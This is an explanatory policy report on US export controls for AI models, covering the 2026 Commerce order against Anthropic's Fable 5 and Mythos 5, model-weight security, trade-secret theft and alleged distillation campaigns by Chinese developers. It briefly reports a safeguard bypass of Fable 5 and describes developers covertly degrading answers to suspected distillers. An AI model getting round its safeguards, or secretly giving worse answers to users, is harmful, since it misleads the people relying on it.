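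BIS used the number of training operations as a stand-in for capability because researchers had found that models generally improve with more computation. It did not control smaller models because copies already existed around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear. One weakness of counting operations is that a developer with a more efficient training method can build a better model and stay below the threshold.

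BIS adopted a presumption of denial for most countries because anyone who obtained a model's weights, such as a terrorist group, could keep using the model indefinitely and pass on copies. BIS was more lenient with 18 close allies. Companies based there could often receive weights without a license if they met security requirements, and American and allied developers could let foreign employees work with the weights.

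The control also applied to weights trained abroad on controlled chips. BIS warned American cloud companies that the US subsidiary of a foreign company could train a covered model in the United States and then send the weights to its parent. It told them to ask such customers whether they planned to export the weights, since a company that helped with an illegal export could also be liable.

BIS excluded published weights from the control. Developers could also give a published model up to 2 × 10^25 operations of further training, and sometimes more, without the result becoming controlled. BIS also excluded any private model less capable than the best published one, reasoning that nobody would bother to divert the weaker model.

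The last exclusion meant the control would cover less as open-weight models improved. If Chinese open-weight models are as close to the frontier as Graylin and Rosenwasser believe, 4E091 would now cover only the few private models clearly ahead of them.

According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's watchdog agency, the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, even though BIS had decided not to enforce it. The entry stayed on the control list until November 19, as Morrison Foerster confirms. The Commerce Department therefore had a control on weights available in June, but it used a different and much broader tool. Many people had assumed that the entry was gone after BIS's decision, and Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein both described the rule as rescinded when they analyzed the order against Anthropic.

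### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public. Mythos 5 is especially good at finding flaws in software, and the company intended it for government bodies and selected companies. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic needed a license to send either model abroad, to transfer it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person in the United States, including its own employees. The requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top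 AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as Rozenshtein describes it. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards. News reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He said the government used export controls reluctantly and as a last resort.

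Anthropic considered the bypass much less serious. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, publicly known software flaws that other models could find without a bypass. Testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a way to defeat them broadly. Anthropic said no developer could yet prevent every bypass, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

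Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence, so outsiders had little basis for judging the threat. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked him to lift the restrictions. Their opinion of the threat deserves some weight, although they also had reason to want the models back for their own work defending computer systems. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic did not address Sacks's most damaging claim, that the company had refused an earlier request to fix or withdraw Fable 5.

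Some observers suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. A less hostile explanation is that officials had seen a demonstration involving Fable 5 but not its competitors. Even then, they would have needed to test the competitors before concluding that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous.

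On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same capability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the restrictions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

### From partial easing to full withdrawal

On June 26, Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. The partners were American organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allied countries had lost cyber capabilities because of the shutdown, so restoring access only for American organizations left much of that problem unsolved. Mayer Brown's client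 briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Lutnick did not address exemptions for Fable 5.

The department withdrew the order completely on June 30, after what Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* describes as a national security review with Anthropic. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick told the company that the models no longer needed a license, even for release to foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

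Lutnick said he was withdrawing the controls because of BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. He did not concede that the department lacked the power to impose them, so it could use the same theory again.

The order went much further than the rule on weights that BIS had declined to enforce.

| | Control 4E091 | June 12 order |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Public rule for every developer | Private letter to one company |
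| Coverage | Private weights of models above a training threshold | Two named models, including use over the internet |
| Foreign users of a hosted model | No new restrictions | License required |
| Foreign employees of an American developer | Exempt | License required |
| Close allies | Exceptions and easier licensing | No exemption |

The treatment of employees is the hardest part to justify on security grounds. Anthropic's engineers were the people who could fix any serious weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and many of them were foreign nationals.

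### The two provisions the department cited

Lutnick relied partly on section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which allows BIS to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries or serve their purposes. Those countries include China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding a risk, but knows of no precedent for using that risk to justify a worldwide license requirement.

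A nationality rule would keep out ordinary Canadian users more reliably than trained spies. The department could argue that a narrower order would fail because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in Canada, which is true, but the same officer could evade a nationality rule by using an American's account. Anthropic also had no dependable way to apply such a rule to anyone.

BIS normally uses "is informed" letters more narrowly. Just Security explains that the agency has regularly sent them to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader rule. Those companies know their customers and can stop a shipment. Fable 5, by contrast, is used by hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic's statement.

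The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The four House members asked whether the department had followed that section's interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

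There is a practical case for Kessler's view, because officials cannot spend months consulting other agencies if a model on sale today can help someone attack a power grid. But if a letter is enough to designate any new model, the formal process does little to limit the department. Officials could have acted immediately and completed the process afterward, preserving some of the protection Congress wrote into the law.

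### Does a reply to a prompt release technology?

Even if the department followed the right procedure, it still needed an export to regulate. Fable 5's weights might count as technology under the EAR. But the order applied to the model itself, and Mayer Brown observes that Lutnick did not name any item whose development, production or use required the model. (The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and refers to something else.)

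Suppose a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarize a contract. The customer receives a page of text and never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review finds that, on that reading, calling the exchange a release of the model is "a considerable stretch."

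BIS's old opinions on cloud computing support the same conclusion, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the agency's website in June 2026. When BIS restricted model weights in 2025, it let people use the same models through apps and programming interfaces so that they could benefit from a model without getting a copy.

The department's best answer is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. If a rival can reproduce much of a model from enough of its outputs, giving that rival access begins to look like transferring the technology.

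Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a chatbot's answer to a program's machine-readable object code. The EAR exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If object code isn't a release despite the possibility of this difficult reconstruction, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answer one.

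The comparison fits foreigners inside the United States better than users abroad, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports. Sending a program's object code to another country can still be an export of software. But that does not help the department much, because a customer in Toronto does not receive Fable 5's object code either.

Critics also argue that the House would not have passed the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had this power. This is only modest evidence, because Congress sometimes passes laws to settle a doubt, and one chamber's opinion in 2026 does not determine what Congress meant in 2018. BIS's choice in November to license the chips used for foreign rentals, rather than the remote access itself, is stronger evidence.

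### Could the replies themselves be technology?

Rozenshtein suggested that an individual answer from a model could count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for conducting cyberattacks. This theory avoids the problem of release because the user plainly receives the answer, whether or not it reveals the model's weights.

This theory makes sense for a small number of dangerous answers. An engineer who emailed the same instructions to a foreign government might need a license, and it would be odd if the engineer could avoid the requirement by having a model write the email. The theory would not cover the contract summary, which has nothing to do with any controlled item. To justify blocking every answer, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, a point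 the two sides disputed.

Harvard Law Review adds that the order did not mention individual answers or say which controlled items they might help someone build. The department would also be restricting answers the model had not yet generated, which resembles the potential access that BIS has said is not a release. Rozenshtein published his analysis the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so his view that the legal framework was plausible was not based on the letter's wording.

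Anthropic could also have argued that its models fall under the exception for published software, since the public had wide access to Fable 5. That argument seems weaker because the exception covers material that people can freely obtain and pass on, and nobody outside the company could obtain Fable 5's weights. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the better one, that users never receive the model.

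The government might have had more success in some respects with sanctions law. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the statute behind those sanctions bars restrictions on "informational materials", and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter. It would also have been strange to use sanctions, which are meant for hostile parties, against customers in Canada.

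The export theory could affect many other companies if a court accepted it. Mayer Brown warns that BIS could require licenses for other cloud products, particularly security tools that find software flaws and could also help attackers. The firm also offers a narrower reading, in which BIS was concerned only with what these two models could produce. BIS could clarify the limits by publishing a temporary entry on the control list with technical criteria, so developers would know in advance which models the government considered dangerous.

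### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers, sued the government over the order, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It filed the case in federal court in Washington on June 23. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

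Legion argued that the government had gone beyond ECRA and other statutes, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) explains. It also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials. ECRA exempts BIS from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. Showing that they acted hastily or explained their decisions badly isn't enough.

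The department withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which gave Legion most of what it wanted. No court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful. Courts usually dismiss a case once the dispute has ended, although a challenger can sometimes continue by showing the government is likely to repeat its conduct. Without a ruling, the next developer to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty and will probably comply first, as Anthropic did, because violations can carry criminal penalties.

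### Why published weights are outside the rules

The EAR's exclusion for published material applies once someone makes software or technology available to the public without restricting further distribution. Posting it on an open website is generally enough, even if someone in China then downloads it.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an American developer would have needed a license to send the weights of a very large private model to a hospital in Brazil, and BIS would have presumed it should deny the application. Yet the developer could have posted the same weights online for anyone, including the hospital, without a license.

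BIS accepted this in January 2025 because it knew of no open-weight model above the 10^26 threshold and judged the best ones less powerful than the best private models. It also thought that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. Small research groups use open weights to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies have built leading translation services with them. Outside researchers and foreign governments can examine an open model directly instead of relying on its developer.

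The first of these judgments came into question five days after the rule appeared in the Federal Register, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. BIS had said it would keep monitoring the risks and might reconsider.

BIS could change the exception for published material. It already controls files for 3D-printing guns even after someone posts them online, and it has special rules for encryption code. A similar provision for the weights of very capable models would fit within the EAR, but it would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

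### Are model weights speech?

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licenses to publish encryption software. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the court ruled again. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

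Supporters of open models can similarly argue that weights are information, that researchers publish them so others can study and build on them, and that a license requirement would let officials decide in advance what a researcher may publish. American courts are especially suspicious of such restrictions, known as prior restraints.

However, the argument is harder to make for weights than for source code. Programmers can read source code and learn how a method works, while almost nobody learns anything by reading billions of numbers. In Bernstein's case, the panel limited its reasoning to source code and expressed no view on object code, which weights resemble more closely. A court could therefore decide that a rule on weights mainly regulates what the weights do. The government would then face an easier test, but it would still need to show that the rule served an important interest without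 restricting much more speech than necessary.

A research paper explaining how to train the same model would have much stronger protection. BIS could therefore win the right to require licenses to export weights and still be unable to stop a developer from publishing the training method. A rival with enough chips could use the paper to train its own version, so a control on weights would work best alongside chip controls.

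### Before and after publication

The government has far more power over a model before its developer publishes the weights. Until then, the weights are private technology subject to the EAR, and an "is informed" letter could require the developer to get a license before posting them. Only one company has to comply, and officials can easily locate it. But the constitutional objection is also strongest at this stage, because the government would be stopping publication in advance.

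Once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people in many countries may have copies. BIS could ask the developer to take down the original files, but it could not recall the copies or stop people abroad from sharing them. Anthropic made Fable 5 unavailable everywhere within hours, but a developer could not do that with an open-weight model that turned out to be dangerous.

The government faced the same problem in 1979. It persuaded a federal judge that the danger justified a prior restraint barring the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government abandoned the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information and made the order useless.

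### Should the United States restrict the release of open weights?

The first argument for restricting open-weight models is that their release cannot be undone. The developer of a hosted model can correct a weakness in its safeguards, ban an abusive customer or withdraw the model. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and run it privately, so the developer may never learn of the misuse. A published model also gives Chinese developers a free starting point, which is especially valuable if the chip controls have left them unable to train one as good.

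Opponents reply that foreign users who lose access to American open models will use Chinese ones, which the OpenRouter figures suggest are already popular. Companies that build on Chinese models learn to use Chinese tools, and Chinese developers gain users whose experience helps them improve. Restriction would also deprive American researchers and startups of a cheap way to build products, and it would not make dangerous capabilities unavailable if a comparable Chinese model were free to download.

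Whether this objection succeeds depends on the model. If an American model is no more capable than Chinese models that anyone can download, restricting it creates burdens and prevents almost no misuse. If it is much better at something dangerous, restricting it can delay the spread of that ability until Chinese developers catch up. BIS used this comparison in 4E091 when it exempted private models weaker than the best published one. It could use the same test for open weights by requiring a license only for models that would add substantially to the dangerous capabilities already available.

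A delay would be more useful against some dangers than others. If a model can find serious software flaws, defenders with early access can use a few months to repair many of them. A few months would do much less to prepare a country for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because developing vaccines and building stockpiles takes longer. In that case, restriction would provide enough time only if Chinese developers were far behind or also held back their own models.

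A developer could also offer a new model through its own servers first and publish the weights later, if experience showed the risks were acceptable. When BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, it hoped a similar staged release would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the most advanced weights spread worldwide. A voluntary version would raise fewer constitutional problems than a license, but a developer competing with free Chinese models would have a strong reason to keep the waiting period short.

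## How are models protected from theft and copying?

Export controls depend on people applying for licenses. BIS can tell Anthropic where it may send a model's private weights, but a license requirement won't stop a hacker from stealing them, an engineer from leaving with the company's methods, or a competitor from training its own model on Claude's answers. Developers have to prevent most of these losses themselves, though the government can warn them and can sometimes punish the people responsible afterward.

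The damage depends on what the taker gets.

| Loss | What the taker gets | What the taker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The complete model, to run or retrain without its safeguards | Chips to run it, and the know-how to build the next one |
| Stolen know-how | Cheaper or better ways to build many models | Chips, data and months of training |
| Copied behavior | Better performance on the kinds of task it copied | A capable model of its own to improve |

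### Stolen weights and RAND's security levels

Someone who steals a model's weights skips the months of training on thousands of chips and needs only a few servers to run it. The loss is also permanent. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers. Someone posted them online about a week later, and Meta could not get them back.

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the think tank RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. They also defined five security levels (SLs) by the kind of attacker each should usually stop.

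| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Some protections are simple in principle, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people access them, and limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At 10 megabits per second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy it out, while the same connection could carry text answers to thousands of users. Anthropic announced bandwidth limits of this kind in May 2025.

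These measures also slow down researchers, who want easy access to the weights. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, some developers still kept weights on researchers' own computers, though the speaker expected them to move the weights into data centers.

Developers' public commitments have mostly fallen short of SL5. Anthropic's May 2025 standard was meant to stop criminals and corporate spies, but not state hackers who specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, and lower levels for several other dangerous abilities. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights but sets no minimum level. Developers do not publicly state which level they have reached, as the FAR.AI speaker noted,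 so outsiders have little way to check.

Even the top level lacked a detailed specification until May 2026, when the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared, two years after RAND named the level. The document argues that AI data centers need their own standards that protect productivity and that developers can update as the technology changes.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. He warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. If he is right, a developer can become less secure even when its defenses stay the same, because a criminal group with a good hacking model may be able to do what once took a state agency.

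### Stolen know-how and the Linwei Ding case

Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across source code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, while weights are stored in files that a developer can lock up. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can give away some know-how in a brief conversation, which a limit on outgoing data would not prevent. The report identifies 44 kinds of attack and proposes five security levels for know-how, modeled on those for weights.

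The best-known prosecution in this area is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he began taking confidential files in 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was recruiting him. The files covered the chips, other hardware and software that Google uses to train large AI models. In 2023 he founded a company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

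Police arrested Ding in March 2024, almost two years after the thefts began. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Each espionage count carried a maximum sentence of 15 years, compared with 10 for each trade secret count, but required proof that he intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

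Judge Vince Chhabria decided in August that prosecutors had not proved this, so he threw out the espionage counts but upheld the others. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, although Business Today (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

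The ruling is in tension with Sullivan's reasoning for the chip controls, which treats help for a Chinese company as help for the state. A criminal court has to decide what the defendant intended. Prosecutors' evidence that Ding applied to a talent program sponsored by Shanghai's government and praised China's AI policy to investors was not enough to prove that he intended to help the state. Someone who steals for a Chinese startup may therefore face only the lesser charge, even if the technology later reaches the army.

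The State Department could punish Ding's business partners without proving his intentions. On October 19 it sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus, a startup incubator, had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Americans may no longer invest in the five or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

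The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. Foley & Lardner's client briefing *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* dates the act's first use to February 2026. The law firm explains that lawsuits and prosecutions often fail when the people who profit from a theft are overseas. Sanctions can at least give a foreign investor who wants American money a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from.

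### What distillation can and cannot transfer

A company can copy some of what a model does without taking any files. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to produce similar answers. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own answers, then train the student to get higher grades.

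Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that leading developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how well distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can work. It trained a fairly small open-weight model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, its own reasoning model. The Alibaba model then solved 73 percent of the problems on a hard American mathematics contest, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained the same model by trial and error, without R1's examples.

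But Alibaba's model was already good at mathematics. A student model has to be capable before it can learn much from a teacher's answers, and making it capable takes most of the chips and data. The answers don't include the teacher's weights or its developer's training methods. The student improves mainly on the kinds of question its developer thought to ask. A company that only imitates will struggle to overtake the teacher, although it can catch up by distillation and then continue with its own training.

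Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons. That seems right, because the company copying the model chooses which answers to train on, though it could also choose to add its own safeguards.

### What American developers and agencies allege

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. Google later reported similar attempts against its Gemini models.

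Anthropic published the most specific figures in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

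The White House made a broader accusation in an April 23 memo. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described "coordinated campaigns" that "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*.

On September 8 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026): DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew. They also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5,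 the model at the center of the June export order, to train its Kimi K3.

Parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies list the American models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. Later versions of V3 may explain some of these entries, but the original R1 cannot have been distilled from GPT-5. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a license allowing almost any use.

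These mistakes do not make the main accusation false, and Anthropic based its account on its own records. But the companies and agencies making the accusations hold nearly all the evidence, so outsiders have to trust them on the details.

### China's defense

PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'* reports that China's embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander". In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

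The US agencies agree that the technique is legitimate, but they object that the companies used it on models without permission, in breach of the developers' terms. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long-running global debate over where standard practice becomes fraud, and American developers are open to a similar complaint because they trained their models on huge numbers of books and websites without the authors' agreement. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, though the company paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies.

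By similar reasoning, training on another company's text may be lawful in itself. The stronger claims against the Chinese companies are that they used false accounts and broke agreements.

### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, said theft through distillation was "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. Responding to the Ding sanctions, China's commerce ministry attributed China's progress to basic research, sustained investment and independent innovation.

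The number of exchanges gives a rough idea of how much Claude's answers could have contributed. If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they totaled about 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many, so Claude's answers cannot have supplied most of what these models know. They could still have mattered a great deal in the last stage of training, when developers use far fewer examples to teach a model to reason, write code or use tools. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to improve Alibaba's small model.

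DeepSeek's success is harder to explain by its 150,000 exchanges, though it may have taken more from other developers. The agencies also call its $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. They may be right, but DeepSeek had already said that the figure covered only V3's final training, not the earlier research.

All of this makes it more plausible that distillation is "one factor among several" in the models' general ability than that it is the "critical core". Distillation could account for much more of particular skills such as coding. Only the Chinese developers could test this directly, by training the same model again without the copied answers.

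Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because large-scale copying also requires advanced chips. This is only partly convincing. The developer copying a model needs chips, but the original runs on American ones, and copying is meant to reach a given level of ability with less computing. If distillation works as well as Anthropic says, limiting China's chips achieves less than it otherwise would.

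Distillation also leaves a developer dependent on access to the teacher model. Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). MiniMax's behavior partly supports his argument. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A developer that relies so heavily on the newest American model would suffer if it lost access, although it would keep whatever it had already learned.

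### Proposed remedies

**Contract terms.** OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. They can close the account of a customer who breaches these terms, but a lawsuit is much harder to win against a company with few assets in the United States. Copyright adds little protection, because both companies' terms give customers any rights that exist in the outputs.

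Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In February it said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, where it had found the most fraud. Stricter checks would catch more fraud, but they would also burden students and small companies that can't easily prove who they are.

**Sharing threat information.** A distillation campaign spread over several developers and cloud companies may look harmless to each of them. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and the three agencies want the whole industry to do the same. This is probably the cheapest remedy, though competitors that exchange information about customers must heed privacy and antitrust law.

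**Less useful answers.** The agencies also advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect malicious distillation, so that models trained on those answers perform worse. Anthropic is working on a similar method that would not affect legitimate customers. If a developer wrongly suspects a hospital or security team, that customer could receive worse answers without knowing it.

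**Entity List designations.** BIS could add the companies to the Entity List, but Z.ai's history suggests this would not stop the copying. BIS listed Z.ai in January 2025, when it was called Zhipu, and the agencies say it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. A listing mainly cuts off chips and other goods, and it is unsettled whether a hosted model's answer counts as an export.

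Designation would hurt Alibaba more, because the US government had approved it to buy H200s. The government was thus willing to allow sales of advanced chips to a company that its own security agencies accused of taking American technology on an industrial scale.

**Sanctions and new laws.** The law behind the Ding sanctions might also apply to distillers, but it covers trade secrets, and a developer would have trouble claiming that its model's answers are secret when it sells them to anyone with an account. Congress could avoid that problem by directly penalizing large-scale extraction through fraudulent accounts.

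The Remote Access Security Act would instead use licenses to control remote access. BIS would still have to put hosted models on the control list, and the license requirement would bind the American seller much more effectively than the Chinese buyer. A developer that already bans Chinese customers would become legally required to do so, but it would still have to find those using false names.

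## How well are the chip controls enforced?

US prosecutors have exposed several large chip-smuggling operations since 2025, but the biggest had allegedly sent hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers to China before they exposed it. Public estimates suggest several hundred thousand restricted AI chips reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Most probably got there through diversion, in which someone redirects an exported item to a forbidden user, place or use after it has left the seller.

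### What officials have to find out

To stop diversion, BIS has to know who controls the buyer, where the chips are, and what the seller knew about their destination.

Chinese companies can get controlled chips without smuggling by buying them through foreign subsidiaries. Exporters have needed a license to supply these subsidiaries since November 2023, but BIS had to publish a reminder on May 31, 2026. The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) reports that an unsigned paper circulating in Washington had warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened" to these subsidiaries. It was unclear how many chips they had bought, and some sellers may have misread the rule.

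Chips are also hard to follow after a sale. Tom's Hardware points out that individual chips become much harder to trace once a manufacturer has built them into servers. BIS's main tool is the end-use check, in which an officer visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there. The check requires the host government's cooperation and shows only whether the goods were there that day.

Knowledge is the hardest part of a violation to prove. An exporter that ships a restricted chip directly to China needs a license regardless of what it knows. But until November 2026, an exporter shipping to a company in Thailand generally needed one only if it knew that the chips would go on to China or that the buyer had a Chinese parent company. When a sale passes through several brokers, each can claim to have believed the paperwork. A criminal conviction also requires proof that the defendant knew the conduct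 was unlawful.

### BIS's budget and staff

Congress gave BIS $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year and about $235 million for 2026. The budget pays for roughly 600 employees, who write the rules, review license applications and investigate violations for every kind of dual-use product. About a dozen export control officers work overseas. In 2023, one officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

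The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has an enforcement budget of $122 million a year, according to SoftwareSeni, a technology company's blog. In the largest smuggling prosecution so far, a single customer bought servers worth about 20 times that amount. In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) finds shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases and also contrasts BIS's resources with the money in the trade.

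The comparison somewhat understates enforcement, because the FBI and Homeland Security also investigate smuggling. The Justice and Commerce Departments said in a joint statement on November 17 that 17 defendants had been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration (Department of Justice, 2026). They also said fines in export control cases had risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration.

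These figures show that officials are working harder, but not what share of smuggling they catch. Prosecutions can increase because smuggling has increased, and a few large settlements can account for most of a year's fines.

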